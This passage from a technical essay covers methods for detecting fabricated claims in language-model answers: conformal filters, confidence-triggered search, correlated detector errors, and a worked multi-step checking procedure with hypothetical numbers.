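In one biography of a Canadian journalist, the filter removed his birth date and three award nominations but kept the information about his newspaper, books and teaching, which left the biography vaguer but still useful.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and questions. When thresholds were fitted on only 25 questions, the share of clean answers varied across data splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. An answer with no claims left also counts as correct.

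This matters when a model repeats a falsehood every time. Suppose 30% of the calibration answers contain a false claim that appears in all five extra answers. Only a threshold above the highest possible score would remove those claims, and it would remove every other claim too, so a guarantee of 80% would leave every answer empty. Breaking ties with a second score might save some claims, but only if that score separates the repeated falsehoods from true claims.

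### When users ask different questions

The proof assumes that the new question and the calibration questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. This holds if all of them are drawn at random from the same pool, but not if a developer calibrates on questions about famous people and users ask about obscure ones.

A filter can meet a 90% guarantee on average and still do poorly on one group of questions. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard, and the filter produces clean answers to 97.5% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. The average is 90%. If users later ask equal numbers of each, it drops to about 79%, although neither the model nor the filter has changed.

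Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested a case where the assumption fails by calibrating filters on claims from GPT-4 and applying them to answers from small open models. The share of clean answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and it fell a long way on maths problems.

They also replaced some of the true claims in test answers with plausible false ones. The share of clean answers dropped sharply as the number of replacements grew. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set brought that share back to the target but left many more answers empty. The models and most of the scorers in these experiments could consult a reference text, so answers from memory may well be harder to filter.

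Later methods try to relax the assumption or adapt the threshold. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) has an extension that calibrates groups of questions separately, which would help with the easy and hard questions above if the system can tell them apart. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), which is about translating instructions into formal logic, first sets aside any instruction that looks unlike the calibration data, though no test on a finite sample can catch every unusual input. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses a different problem, which is that in reasoning the remaining steps must also make sense together.

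For references, a developer could calibrate the threshold on a random sample of real requests by looking up every reference in the answers, and repeat this whenever the model or its users change. This would take a lot of work, but the results would also provide an up-to-date base rate of fabricated references.

### Uncertainty as a trigger for search

A doubtful score can prompt a search instead of a refusal. In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) tested whether a model's confidence in its answer from memory can show when a search is worthwhile. They used two open Qwen3 models, sets of about 2,000 questions and two kinds of document collection, and measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

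The baseline was the best search policy that ignored the individual question, such as searching for a random half of the questions, so it resembles random abstention. When the system could read only one passage for every two questions, searching when confidence was low raised accuracy over this baseline by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points across all seven settings.

Searching can also make answers worse. On trivia questions, the larger model's accuracy fell from 68.2% when it answered from memory to 61.6% when it was given five passages from a large Wikipedia index, because the passages often led it to replace right answers with wrong ones. Keeping the answer from memory when the model's confidence is high can help. This raised the smaller model's accuracy on the same questions by about 5 points, even when it could have searched for every question.

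Much of the benefit disappeared when Dong and colleagues accounted for time. Writing an answer from memory took nearly as long as answering with one passage, so at equal speed the confidence rule did better in only three of the seven settings. But when someone checks an answer that a model has already written from memory, that time has already been spent. The comparison at equal numbers of passages is therefore more relevant here, though the experiment measured improvement in answers rather than detection of false ones.

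*Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) found that simple uncertainty scores did better than more elaborate search triggers on questions that need one fact, and about as well on questions that need several. The simple scores led to fewer than one search per question on average, but still did worse than an ideal trigger. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) combines three signals: the model's stated confidence, its consistency, and how clearly a search index distinguishes relevant documents about the names the model mentions. The third signal comes from outside the model, so it might reveal an unfamiliar title that the model treats as familiar.

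After a search, the checker needs to compare the claim with the retrieved evidence directly rather than rely on an uncertainty score. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that such scores may not rise when the evidence contradicts the answer.

### Detectors that miss the same claims

Combining two detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives an example from a model that reads images as well as text. One uncertainty score caught 88.5% of hallucinations and another caught 90.6%. Flagging an output when either score flagged it caught 92.4%. This would have been 98.9% if their misses had been independent, but the two scores often missed the same hallucinations.

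Two scores based on the same model's uncertainty are likely to miss many of the same errors. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors that use a model's own signals with detectors that retrieve outside evidence. The two types caught different errors, and simple combinations did better than any single method.

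Xue and colleagues estimated the best detection possible using only one model's repeated answers to the same question, and found that existing methods were already close to that limit. Comparing those answers with a second model's answers raised the limit, even when the second model was weaker.

To save computation, their final method uses the second model only for answers of middling consistency. It passes highly consistent answers and flags highly inconsistent ones directly. This makes sense for the average question, but the second model never checks falsehoods that the first model repeats consistently, such as an invented book that it attributes to the same authors every time.

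### One procedure for a mixed answer

Suppose an agent's answer contains claims about its tools, a list of references and other facts from memory. A combined procedure could work like this:

1. Split the answer into claims and sort them by the evidence that could settle them.
2. Compare claims about what the tools did or returned with the trace. Remove or correct any that it contradicts.
3. Look up every reference, however confident the model is. Pass those with a matching record and send the rest to a wider search or a person.
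4. Give every other claim two uncertainty scores, such as one from repeated questions and one from a probe. If either is above its threshold, send the claim to search or a person.
5. If the evidence still doesn't settle a claim, withhold it or label it unverified, depending on the cost of an error.

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) proposes a similar cascade that never counts an unknown claim as supported. Claims that pass only the uncertainty scores should also be labeled differently from claims with a matching record, because they haven't been checked against any evidence.

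This example of the procedure uses hypothetical numbers. An answer contains 100 claims, 20 of them fabricated. Ten claims are about tools, and checking the trace catches the one that is false. Three of the 25 references are fabricated. The lookup catches two but misses the third because its title is close to a real one. It also fails to find four real works, so six references go on to the next check, two fabricated and four real.

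Of the other 65 claims, 16 are invented and 49 are true. Each uncertainty score catches 12 of the invented claims and wrongly flags 7 of the true ones. If the two scores' errors are independent, the second score catches three of the four invented claims that the first misses. Only one true claim is flagged by both scores, so they wrongly flag 13 in total. Together they send on 28 claims, including 15 of the 16 invented ones.

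Now suppose the scores share errors about as much as the two scores for the image-reading model do. The second score catches only one of the four inventions that the first misses, so three go undetected. Both scores flag the same five true claims, so there are nine false alarms in total.

| Claims | Number | Invented | Sent on, independent errors | Inventions passed, independent errors | Sent on, shared errors | Inventions passed, shared errors |
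|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About tools | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| References | 25 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Everything else | 65 | 16 | 28 | 1 | 22 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 34 | 2 | 28 | 4 |

If the search or the person gives the right result for every claim, the final answer has 82 claims with two inventions in the first case, and 84 claims with four inventions in the second. The share of inventions falls from 20% to 2.4% or 4.8%. Both versions do much better than chance, since they catch 15 inventions by sending on 28 of the 65 other claims, and sending on 28 at random would catch only about seven.

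Shared errors are hard to notice in use because they reduce the number of claims sent for review. A team that watched only the review queue would see it shrink from 34 claims to 28 and might conclude that the answers had improved, even though twice as many fabrications were going undetected.

Assuming that every review gives the right answer is also optimistic. Some of the 28 other claims may concern private events or statistics with no source, which no search can confirm or refute. If the system withheld all 28, the reader would avoid 15 fabricated claims but lose 13 true ones.

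To estimate how many inventions pass, the team has to check some of the claims that passed. Checking claims from one answer isn't enough. A person who checked ten of the 43 other claims that passed in the second case would have a 44% chance of finding none of the three inventions. Checking ten such claims from each of 20 similar answers would uncover about 14 inventions if the scores share errors and about five if they don't.
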